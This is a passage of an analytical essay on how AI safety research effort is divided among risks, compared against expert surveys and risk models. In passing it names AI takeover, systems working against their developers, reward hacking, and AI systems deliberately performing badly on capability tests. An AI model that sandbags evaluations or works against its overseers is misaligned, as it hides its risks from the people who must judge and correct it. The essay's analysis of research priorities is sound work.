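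Whether a finding of skew survives depends on which benchmarks count as defensible. Counting every answer in a survey, including zeros and typing errors, makes it almost impossible to establish skew, while counting only the median makes almost any field look skewed. A reasonable test is whether someone can support an estimate with reasons that hold up under questioning. This would exclude careless answers but keep a well-argued estimate of one in a million. Using the middle half of the answers is simpler, but it discards half the respondents without examining their reasons. Whichever method a critic chooses, the finding is more convincing if the critic fixes the range before counting any papers.

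The rule also limits what critics can blame on the people in a field. Suppose that 75% of a field's work is on misaligned AI, that most of its researchers trained as computer scientists, and that a critic says this training explains why they work too much on misaligned AI. If the benchmark is 50%, the field is 25 percentage points over it, and the critic has an excess to explain. If the benchmark is 80%, the field is five points under it, and the critic would have to explain why computer scientists neglect misaligned AI. Until it is settled whether the field does too much or too little of this work, critics have no established skew to attribute to the researchers' backgrounds.

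### What researchers work on

Real fields are harder to judge than invented ones because nobody knows precisely what share of the research each topic gets. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% were on enhancing human feedback, which uses people's judgements to train models, and 24% were on interpretability. None dealt mainly with the safety of several AI systems interacting, or with controlling systems that may be working against their developers.

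Delaney and colleagues warn that such a count cannot identify good funding opportunities by itself. A funder also needs to know how promising an approach is, whether it could do harm and who is best placed to pursue it. A topic with no papers may still have researchers, because companies leave some safety research unpublished, for instance when it would help competitors or attackers.

A wider search can also find research on topics that seem neglected when only three companies are counted. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, which also covers academic and independent work, lists 22 outputs on control and 24 on aligning multiple AI systems. The review and the three-company count differ too much in scope for a comparison to measure growth.

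Some of the review's gaps are deliberate, and any topic that a review's definition excludes will look neglected in its count. This review leaves out misuse, policy and indirect risks, so its six entries on testing whether models could help people build weapons of mass destruction are not evidence that the field neglects those weapons.

Counting people instead of papers raises the same problem. Organisations dedicated to AI safety had the equivalent of roughly 1,100 full-time staff in 2025, about 600 of them in technical work. But the *Shallow review* gives the number of people working on "iterative alignment" (repeatedly adjusting models to improve their behaviour) as more than 500 "in some sense", mostly in the teams that prepare AI companies' models for release. Counting all of them as safety researchers could nearly double the technical total and make iterative alignment almost half of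 it.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* measures research effort by subject, using papers from five AI companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. It credits each institution with a fraction of each paper, equal to the institution's share of the authors. By this measure, 4% of the companies' papers on generative AI and 6% of the universities' dealt with high-risk areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. The paper describes the companies' neglect of these risks as severe.

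Those percentages are shares of all generative AI research. Only 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities' were about safety or reliability, or about 670 papers after adjusting for authorship. The keyword search for high-risk areas also found many papers outside safety research, and only 18% of those on finance, for example, counted as safety papers. Combining these figures suggests that high-risk areas account for about 17% of safety research, three times their share of all generative AI research.

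Whether 17% is too little depends on the probability of catastrophe. If the high-risk areas together threaten ten million deaths, as in the first illustration, and all the other safety papers help to prevent extinction, the skew ratio of the high-risk areas is 0.7 using the superforecasters' median and about 4 using the AI experts' median. Neither assumption is realistic, but they allow a rough test of the rule. Under these assumptions, the areas are under-studied only for readers who put the probability of extinction below about 0.6%, so the finding does not survive the disagreement between the two groups.

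The paper's explanation for the neglect has the same weakness. It attributes the neglect to commercial incentives and an "x-risk" ideology that emphasises unlikely catastrophes, which it argues spread from the companies to universities. Yet the universities, which do not depend on selling the models, devoted only about two percentage points more of their research to these areas than the companies did. Commercial incentives may explain that difference, but they do not explain well why the share is low in both. If a reader accepts the AI experts' 3%, there is also no shortfall for ideology to explain.

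### From methods to risks

Most counts of safety research sort it by method, while experts assign probabilities to scenarios, so anyone comparing the two has to decide how much of the work on each method to attribute to each risk.

The papers that Delaney and colleagues collected show how much this decision matters. They concern large-scale misuse and accidents, but the count does not separate the two. The last column of the table shows one rough way to separate them.

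| Research category | Papers | Risk it could reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | Misaligned AI or misuse |
| Interpretability | 19 | Misaligned AI or misuse |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 | Misaligned AI or misuse |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Misaligned AI or misuse |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Misaligned AI |
| Honest AI | 3 | Misaligned AI |
| Safety by design | 2 | Misaligned AI or misuse |
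| Unlearning dangerous abilities | 2 | Mainly misuse |
| Deliberately misaligned test models | 1 | Misaligned AI |

Only seven of the 80 papers (9%) clearly belong to misaligned AI alone. Counting all the ambiguous papers as well raises its share to 98%, and splitting them equally gives 53%. The benchmarks run from 20% to 80%, so the share could be below or above all of them, and we can't tell whether the research is skewed. Even if every expert agreed on a benchmark of 50%, the skew ratio could be anywhere from 0.18 to 1.95. Uncertainty about what the papers are for can change the ratio by a factor of 11, compared with a factor of four for the choice of benchmark.

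Checking the papers' stated purposes would narrow the range, but perhaps not by much. Few of the safety abstracts in Silva's count mention harm to people, so most are unlikely to name a catastrophe. Research can also have effects that differ from its stated purpose. For example, researchers first developed training on human feedback as a safety technique, and it then made chatbots more useful to customers.

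Another approach is to convert the benchmark from risks to methods. Let *w* be a risk's scenario weight and *t* the amount by which a particular method reduces that risk per unit of effort. If each method has its own logarithmic returns, its benchmark share is proportional to

*w*₁*t*₁ + *w*₂*t*₂ + …

with one term for each risk. A method that helps against two risks gets credit for both, so nobody has to assign its papers to only one of them.

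80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* gives alignment audits as an example of such a method. Audits make it harder for people or AI systems to tamper with an AI system's objectives, so they could help prevent both an AI takeover and a seizure of power by a small group of people. The table compares audits with two more specialised kinds of work: policies that distribute power over AI, and screening of DNA orders to prevent engineered pandemics. It treats all three as equally effective against each risk they address. One imaginary expert gives AI takeover a weight of 50%, a seizure of power by people 30% and engineered pandemics 20%. Another gives them 20%, 60% and 20%.

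| Method | Benchmark share, weights of 50/30/20 | Benchmark share, weights of 20/60/20 |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment audits | 62% | 50% |
| Policies that distribute power | 23% | 38% |
| DNA screening | 15% | 13% |

The experts' weights on AI takeover differ by a factor of 2.5, but their benchmark shares for audits differ by a factor of only 1.2. A field that devoted 40% of its effort to audits would be under-studying them by both benchmarks. A claim that researchers neglect a broadly useful method can therefore hold even when experts disagree too much to support a claim about any one scenario. To make such a claim about real research, we would need figures for how much each method reduces each risk, which neither the 2020 survey nor the Delphi study collected.

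### Whether the largest imbalances are still visible

The case that research is skewed is strongest for topics that get almost no work. If a topic receives 0.05% of the effort, experts who think it should get anywhere from 0.5% to 50% disagree by a factor of 100 but still agree that it is under-studied. Biorisk seems to be such a topic, since Silva found only one paper on it among 2,182. Any expert who attributes more than 0.05% of the total risk to biorisk, and thinks it as tractable as the other risks, would want more research on it.

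That argument holds only if the count included most biorisk research. Biosecurity specialists have little reason to publish at AI conferences, and people who test whether models can help make pathogens may keep the details secret. Papers on safeguards and red-teaming could also reduce biorisk without mentioning it. If 1% of the other papers counted towards biorisk, biorisk's share would be about 20 times as large.

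A count of zero is even more striking, because it is below any benchmark that gives the topic some weight. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* reports no papers on the risks of addiction to AI systems or of forming relationships with them. But its search terms for behavioural risks were variants of "sycophancy", "addictive", "persuasion" and "reward hacking" (when a system exploits flaws in how its developers score it). A paper on loneliness or emotional attachment to chatbots that used none of these words would not appear under that heading, so the zero is a good reason to search again with better terms.

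Extreme power concentration is a better test, because the people who call it neglected have tried to count those working on it, as well as describing the danger. 80,000 Hours knows of a few dozen people at a handful of organisations working to stop AI from putting nearly all power in a few hands, and even fewer who do so full time. As of September 2025, it knew of only one public grant round for this work, worth $4 million, though more money was available privately. A LessWrong post titled *Extreme power concentration* names three groups that do much of the work, and its author openly promotes one of them.

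If "a few dozen" means 40 people who spend half their time on the problem, they amount to 20 full-time staff, or 1.8% of the 1,100 at safety organisations. Based on the Delphi panel's answers about 24 risks, power centralisation should get at least 4.1% of the effort if effort is divided by mean severity, about 8% if it is divided by experts' votes for their top concerns, and roughly 4% to 7% if it is divided by probability of catastrophe, depending on the figures for the less severe risks. The skew ratio is then between about 0.2 and 0.45. Even if all 40 people worked on the problem full time, the ratio would stay below 1 on nearly all these benchmarks.

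Before the mapping problem is considered, then, power concentration appears to be under-studied despite the experts' disagreement. Three further considerations weaken that result.

The Delphi category is much broader than the problem 80,000 Hours describes, because it also includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits and growing inequality. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that many people in government, law, academia and civil society already work against moderate concentrations of power. If only a quarter of the experts' concern were about extreme concentrations of power, the benchmark would be roughly 1% to 2%. A share of 1.8% would then be too high by some benchmarks and too low by others.

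Many other researchers may also be helping to prevent power concentration without describing their work that way. Besides alignment audits, the measures 80,000 Hours lists include better security at AI companies, protection for whistleblowers and rules requiring companies to disclose what their systems can do. If 5% of the remaining staff's effort counted towards the problem, its share would rise from 1.8% to 6.7%, which is within the range of the original benchmarks.

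The third difficulty is tractability. 80,000 Hours does not yet know of any interventions it would confidently direct many people to work on, and warns that publicising the danger could give ideas to people who want power. One of the Delphi experts thought it would be hard to reverse the concentration of power with technical measures alone. Saeri and colleagues point out that a grave risk with no effective mitigation may call for a different response, such as restricting the use of AI or pausing its development. But few people have worked on the problem, so the easiest discoveries may still be available, which would make more research unusually valuable.

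The finding that survives therefore applies only to dedicated work. Few people work mainly on extreme power concentration, and the number is too low for anyone who assigns this risk more than about 2% of the total, thinks it is as tractable as other risks, and believes that other safety work does little to prevent it. Someone who rejects any one of these beliefs may reach the opposite conclusion.

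Researchers can also ask experts directly whether a topic needs more work, leaving them to account for tractability and overlap. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* (2026) reports that 43 of the 59 attendees at the summit on existential risk wanted more or much more effort on AI-enabled takeovers by people, such as a permanent authoritarian state. Most attendees agreed on this even though the group's estimates of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment ranged from 5% to 95%. Besides the objections to the guest list and reading material, one commenter suspected that some attendees had voted to expand everything while others imagined dividing a fixed budget.

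On misaligned AI, though, attendees on average leaned slightly towards less effort. Their answers differed depending on when they expected AI to be able to automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Those who thought this at least 50% likely by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, while those with later dates leaned clearly towards less. Anyone who says the field gives misaligned AI too much or too little attention is therefore also taking a side on how soon such systems will arrive.

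## Ways to judge research allocation without a single benchmark

Funders and research managers must choose between risks even when experts cannot agree on a benchmark. They can ask experts easier questions, build estimates from smaller pieces, or look for a division of effort that works tolerably well under several views.

### Asking where the next unit of effort should go

The organisers of the 2026 summit on existential risk asked whether people working on such risks should put more or fewer resources into each category "on the current margin", meaning given the present division of effort. On a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), the published answers averaged +0.78 for takeovers by people using AI, +0.51 for "better futures" (improving the long-run future if humanity survives) and −0.14 for takeovers by misaligned AI.

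This kind of question lets respondents consider things that scenario weights leave out. One attendee wanted less effort on AI-enabled bioterrorism, because national security agencies would probably deal with it, and more on preventing an authoritarian state, which those agencies might help to create. But each answer depends on what the respondent thinks the field is doing now. If two people both want half of all effort to go to misaligned AI, but one believes it gets 70% today and the other 30%, they will disagree about whether it needs more.

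Some attendees may have imagined a growing budget and others a fixed one, which matters most for scores near zero. A respondent who imagines a growing budget can consistently vote for more of everything, but under a fixed budget, more for one category means less for another. Suppose every attendee gave misaligned AI the same middling priority, but 43% imagined a growing budget and answered +1 while 57% imagined a fixed one and answered −1. The mean would be −0.14, as in the survey, even though everyone agreed about priorities.

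The gap between two categories is more reliable than either score alone, because picturing a larger budget should raise a person's answers to both. Takeovers by people scored 0.92 points higher than takeovers by misaligned AI. Attendees who expected highly capable AI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, while the others leaned towards less. The budget problem can't easily explain this difference, since the others would have to have been more likely to imagine a fixed budget. But even a reliable score gives only a direction, because "more" could mean 5% more or three times as much.

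For the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked more precise questions about 105 areas of technical research. They invited 515 researchers, and 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents rated the areas they knew from 1 to 5 in two ways:

- **Importance:** how far they agreed that solving an area's main problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or doing over $10 billion of damage.
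- **Tractability:** how far they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

The organisers ranked the areas by multiplying the two averages. The table shows six of the areas, with the number of ratings in brackets. The last column gives the variance, averaged over the two questions, as a measure of disagreement. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean.

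| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Rank | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 1 | Not listed |
| Detecting hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 6 | 0.29 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) | 13 | 0.44 |
| Controlling access to models | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 44 | Not listed |
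| Building verifiable and robust AI architectures | 3.92 (12) | 3.33 (12) | 45 | 2.80 |
| Analysing features and circuits inside models | 3.43 (7) | 3.17 (6) | 60 | 2.56 |

On a five-point scale, the variance is about 4 if half the group answers 1 and half answers 5. By that measure, experts were close to unanimous about detecting hidden abilities and deeply divided about verifiable architectures. High ratings leave less room for disagreement, but an area with a mean of 4.38 could still have had a variance of about 2. Respondents agreed that it was worth checking and applying interpretability methods, but disagreed about whether it was worth tracing how individual features and circuits work. A single judgement on whether the field does too much interpretability research would hide that difference.

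O'Brien and colleagues found that six of the ten highest-ranked areas concerned evaluations of dangerous capabilities, a topic on which Silva found only 11 conference papers. These results suggest that academics have neglected such evaluations. They are weaker evidence of neglect across the whole field, because AI companies, government institutes and non-profit organisations also do this work. The ratings may also go out of date faster than estimates of risk, since the next $10 million spent on an area achieves less once other funders have supported it.

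The top rank is based on only three or four ratings, and 29 areas received too few to be ranked. Those 29 include every area under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy, such as methods for mitigating the concentration of power. The survey therefore provides no evidence on several topics that critics call neglected. The organisers mainly invited people who had written leading papers in each area, so respondents were often judging their own subjects. Unsurprisingly, 52 of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable.

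### Asking what research can change

Access control ranked joint third by importance but 44th once the organisers multiplied importance by tractability. They suggest that it and similar security work need larger programmes lasting several years. Tractability therefore depends on the size of the grant and the deadline, so a funder with $500 million could reasonably rank areas differently from one with $10 million.

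The ratings are also too coarse to determine how much effort each area should get. The highest product was 21.25 and the lowest was 4.67, a factor of less than five, and the scale allows a factor of at most 25. It therefore could not reflect a thousandfold difference in how much harm two kinds of research prevent, if one exists.

The Delphi study of 24 risks did not measure tractability, so Saeri and colleagues suggest a separate Delphi study of how well possible mitigations would work.

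In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies long-term AI risk, sent a survey to about 117 people working in that field, and 44 replied. He asked two questions about how likely the future was to be drastically less valuable than it could have been. The first was about a loss caused by "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research", which combines the danger with what research could do about it. The second was about a loss caused by AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% for the first and 30% for the second, and the means were about 30% and 40%.

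The first question is more suitable for a benchmark because it leaves out danger that research could not remove. One respondent answered 10% to the first question and 50% to the second, while another answered 50% to both. They agreed about the danger from misaligned systems, but the second respondent thought technical research could prevent five times as much of it. A benchmark based only on the second question would not reflect that difference.

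Several respondents who gave a lower answer to the first question than to the second explained that researchers might solve the technical problems but developers might ignore the solutions. Others gave a higher answer to the first question, and one of them thought that a massive research effort might also fix coordination failures, so the first question is not simply a part of the second.

Bensinger asked respondents to compare the real future with one in which humanity made a huge effort on safety research. His example was 10,000 top researchers working for 200 years before anyone built human-level AI, or two million researcher-years. With logarithmic returns, raising effort from its present level *x* to a much higher level *X* lowers a risk's probability by

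*A* = *pt* ln(*X*/*x*)

where *A* is the answer to the first question. Dividing *A* by the logarithm gives *pt*, the product of probability and tractability that a benchmark requires. If someone asked the same question about several equally severe risks, the answers could be turned into benchmark shares almost directly. Present effort would make little difference. Suppose one topic has 600 researchers, another has 60, and experts give both the same answer. Comparing a year of their present work with two million researcher-years, the logarithms are 8.1 and 10.4, so the larger topic's benchmark share would be only 28% greater than the smaller one's.

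This calculation extrapolates a long way along the logarithmic curve. If someone believes that two million researcher-years would solve the alignment problem but that the next hundred would achieve nothing, her answer will greatly overstate the value of hiring another researcher. In their 2020 survey, Clarke and colleagues instead asked for the probability of an existential catastrophe if people associated with longtermism, effective altruism and the rationality movement did no further work on AI safety and governance. Comparing that answer with a respondent's ordinary estimate shows how much she expects those people's future work to reduce the risk. Neither question is about a small change in effort, which is what most funders control.

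Respondents also understood Bensinger's first question differently. One who answered 15% and 30% said the first figure would have been about the same as the second if the imagined researchers had built the AI themselves instead of handing over a blueprint. The phrase "drastically less" had no defined threshold. Bensinger would have counted a loss of 10% of the future's value, while some readers thought the phrase meant losing most of it. The MIRI respondents also pushed the sample's figures up, with a mean of 80% on the second question, compared with about 28% among people from other named organisations.

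### Building an estimate from separate steps

Another way to avoid a single broad guess is to split a risk into stages and estimate each one. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, do this for cyberattacks that use language models. Their basic formula is

expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

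For example, if 100 groups each made five attempts a year, with a 2% chance of success per attempt and $10 million of damage per success, the expected damage would be $100 million a year. If AI doubled both the number of attempts and the chance of success, the expected damage would rise to $400 million.

To estimate the probability that an attack succeeds, the model multiplies the probabilities of its steps, such as getting into a network, moving through it undetected, and stealing or encrypting data. Each step's probability is estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps succeeded. Experts first estimate every quantity for an attacker without AI, using historical data where possible. They then estimate it again for an attacker whose language model can solve a given test task but nothing harder. For each quantity, they give a best guess and a range, then discuss their answers and revise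 them. A computer then draws values from these ranges many times to produce a range for the total damage.

A model like this can show which research would help. If every attack has to pass through a certain step, halving the chance of success at that step halves the expected damage. The model can also show which step two experts disagree about, whereas their overall estimates show only that one is more worried than the other.

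However, errors multiply along with the probabilities. Suppose a chain has nine steps and the estimate for each is typically wrong by a factor of two. If the errors are unrelated, many cancel out, and the result is typically wrong by a factor of about eight (2 to the power of √9). If they all go the same way, it is wrong by a factor of 512. A detailed model can therefore be more accurate than a single guess or much less accurate, depending on whether the experts' errors have a common cause.

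Murray and colleagues identify one such cause. If tests fail to reveal everything an AI system can do, perhaps because the system deliberately performs badly, every model based on those tests will understate the risk. Benchmark shares would stay the same if all risk estimates fell by the same factor, but estimates for longer chains would fall further. If each step that depends on AI is estimated 20% too low, a chain with three such steps comes out at 51% of its true probability and one with six at 26%. Research on the six-step risk would then get about half as much effort, relative to research on the three-step risk, as it should.

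Dividing a model into finer steps makes each step easier to estimate but also makes it easier to miss a route. An expert asked whether a state could break into a network may draw on her knowledge of many methods, including some that a detailed model leaves out. Murray and colleagues assign zero probability to unlisted routes, which keeps their calculations simple but tends to make the estimates too low. They also do not link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although more people would probably try if attacks succeeded more often.

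Researchers falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons given for them, to test whether reviewers would notice bad estimates. He objected to all three, which shows that one expert read the estimates critically in a field with plenty of historical data. A reviewer would have far less data to compare with estimates of the chance that an AI system takes over a country.

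The work is also slow. A single model can take experts up to a month of part-time work, and Murray and colleagues' example categories of attacker, target and method for cyberattacks produce 560 combinations before they narrow them down. To save time, they tried using language models in place of experts. The results agreed closely with one of two groups of human experts, which is encouraging but doesn't show which group was right.

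They have tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks. They believe it could also work for biological weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation, but they do not claim this for bias or job losses, and they do not estimate total risk. They also warn that it probably underestimates risks dominated by rare, extreme events, which contribute most of the expected harm in a benchmark that includes extinction. For now, such models are better suited to choosing between defences against one kind of attack than to dividing a research budget among very different dangers.

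### Dividing effort when several benchmarks are defensible

Decision theorists call it deep uncertainty when people cannot agree on the probabilities of outcomes or on how the system that produces them works. A funder in this position can look for an option that does acceptably under many sets of probabilities, rather than the best option under one. Under one rule, minimax regret, the funder works out how far each option falls short of the best one under each view, then chooses the option whose largest shortfall is smallest.

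The earlier illustration of a field that puts 75% of its effort into misaligned AI shows how this works. Assume logarithmic returns and equal tractability, as before. If misaligned AI has a scenario weight *w* and receives a share *x* of the effort, the fraction of the field's effort that is wasted is

1 − (*x*/*w*)^*w* × ((1−*x*)/(1−*w*))^(1−*w*)

A result of 18% means that the field prevents only as much harm as it could with 18% fewer resources, if they were ideally divided. The table gives the waste for three ways of dividing the effort.

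| Share of effort for misaligned AI | Waste if its weight is 20% | Waste if its weight is 50% | Waste if its weight is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 49% | 13% | 1% |
| 60% | 28% | 2% | 9% |
| 50% | 18% | 0% | 18% |

Under the rule for a robust verdict, a field at 75% has no established skew if the defensible weights run from 20% to 80%. A funder may still have a reason to move it to 50%, because that lowers the largest possible share of wasted effort from 49% to 18%. If the weight of 80% is right, however, the move raises the wasted share from 1% to 18%. The funder can accept that risk without claiming to know which weight is right, but a critic could not use the same reasoning to show that the field had made a mistake.

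Someone still has to decide which weights are defensible, and under minimax regret only the two most extreme weights affect the answer. If the defensible range were 50% to 90%, the rule would recommend putting about 72% of effort into misaligned AI, and a field that put 75% there would look almost ideal. Excluding one group of experts can therefore reverse the advice, however large or small that group is. Requiring a division to be acceptable under most benchmarks, not all, reduces the influence of a single extreme view, but the result then depends on how many versions of each view someone includes.

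A funder can also divide its budget among worldviews, or broad sets of beliefs and values, and spend each part according to that worldview. This prevents nearly all the money from going to a worldview in which the stakes are enormous. In the illustration of extinction and ten million deaths, suppose two people accept the superforecasters' probability of 0.38%. One counts ten trillion lives as lost in an extinction, while the other counts only people now alive and cuts the estimate of expected harm to a hundredth. The first would give extinction research 99.97% of the effort and the second 3%. Splitting the budget equally between the two worldviews would give it 51%. Averaging their estimates of expected harm would give it more than 99.9%, so the second person would have almost no influence.

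Under this compromise, the first would consider 48% of the effort wasted and the second 44%, measured as in the table. The method also shifts the dispute to who gets a budget. If the people who hold one worldview split into two similar schools and each claims an equal share of the total, their combined budget grows from a half to two-thirds, although no one has changed their mind about the risks.

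### Comparing researchers' work with their own estimates

An analyst could also test whether researchers are following their own judgement. Each member of a field would state how much weight they give each scenario and how tractable they think it is, and the analyst would compare the benchmark those estimates imply with how the members divide their time. This does not require deciding who is right about the risks. The benchmark is circular, because the estimates come from the field being examined, but that is acceptable when the aim is to check whether the field meets its own standard.

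In the earlier example, the group of 90 loss-of-control researchers and ten pandemic researchers would fail this test if both topics were equally tractable, because its members gave pandemics an average weight of 26% but only 10% of their effort.

The comparison makes more sense for a group than for an individual. A researcher who gives pandemics a weight of 60% may still be right to work on loss of control if she is much better at it, and few people can work well on six subjects at once. Analysts could reduce the effect of individual skill by asking each researcher which subject a talented newcomer with no speciality should work on. If most loss-of-control researchers chose pandemics, their own skills would not explain that answer.

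Of the surveys discussed here, the Delphi study comes closest to providing the necessary data, because it covered both experts' areas of knowledge and their main concerns, and its data are public. The totals suggest that the two differ. Lack of transparency had the most raters but was not among the top five concerns, while power centralisation had about half as many raters and ranked second. If the published data link each person's answers, an analyst could check how often experts' main concerns lie outside the subjects they know. A full test would also need to ask how experts spend their time, because they may know about a risk without working on it. O'Brien and colleagues kept survey responses anonymous, so they could not check whether experts favoured their own research areas.

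The summit survey shows why asking what needs more resources cannot replace this test. Attendees could choose up to three of 14 sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which came tenth, behind advocacy and policy among others. Attendees may still support the current allocation, in which more than half the staff at AI safety organisations do technical work. Someone who thinks technical research deserves half of all effort, and believes it already gets that much, has no reason to choose it.

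If a full test found a gap between researchers' work and their beliefs, critics could look for its cause in training, funding or employers without first settling how likely each catastrophe is. For instance, researchers might say they would rather study pandemics but nobody will pay them to. A match would be harder to interpret, because researchers' beliefs may have guided their choice of work or followed from it. Asking researchers for their estimates when they enter the field and again several years later would help separate these two explanations.
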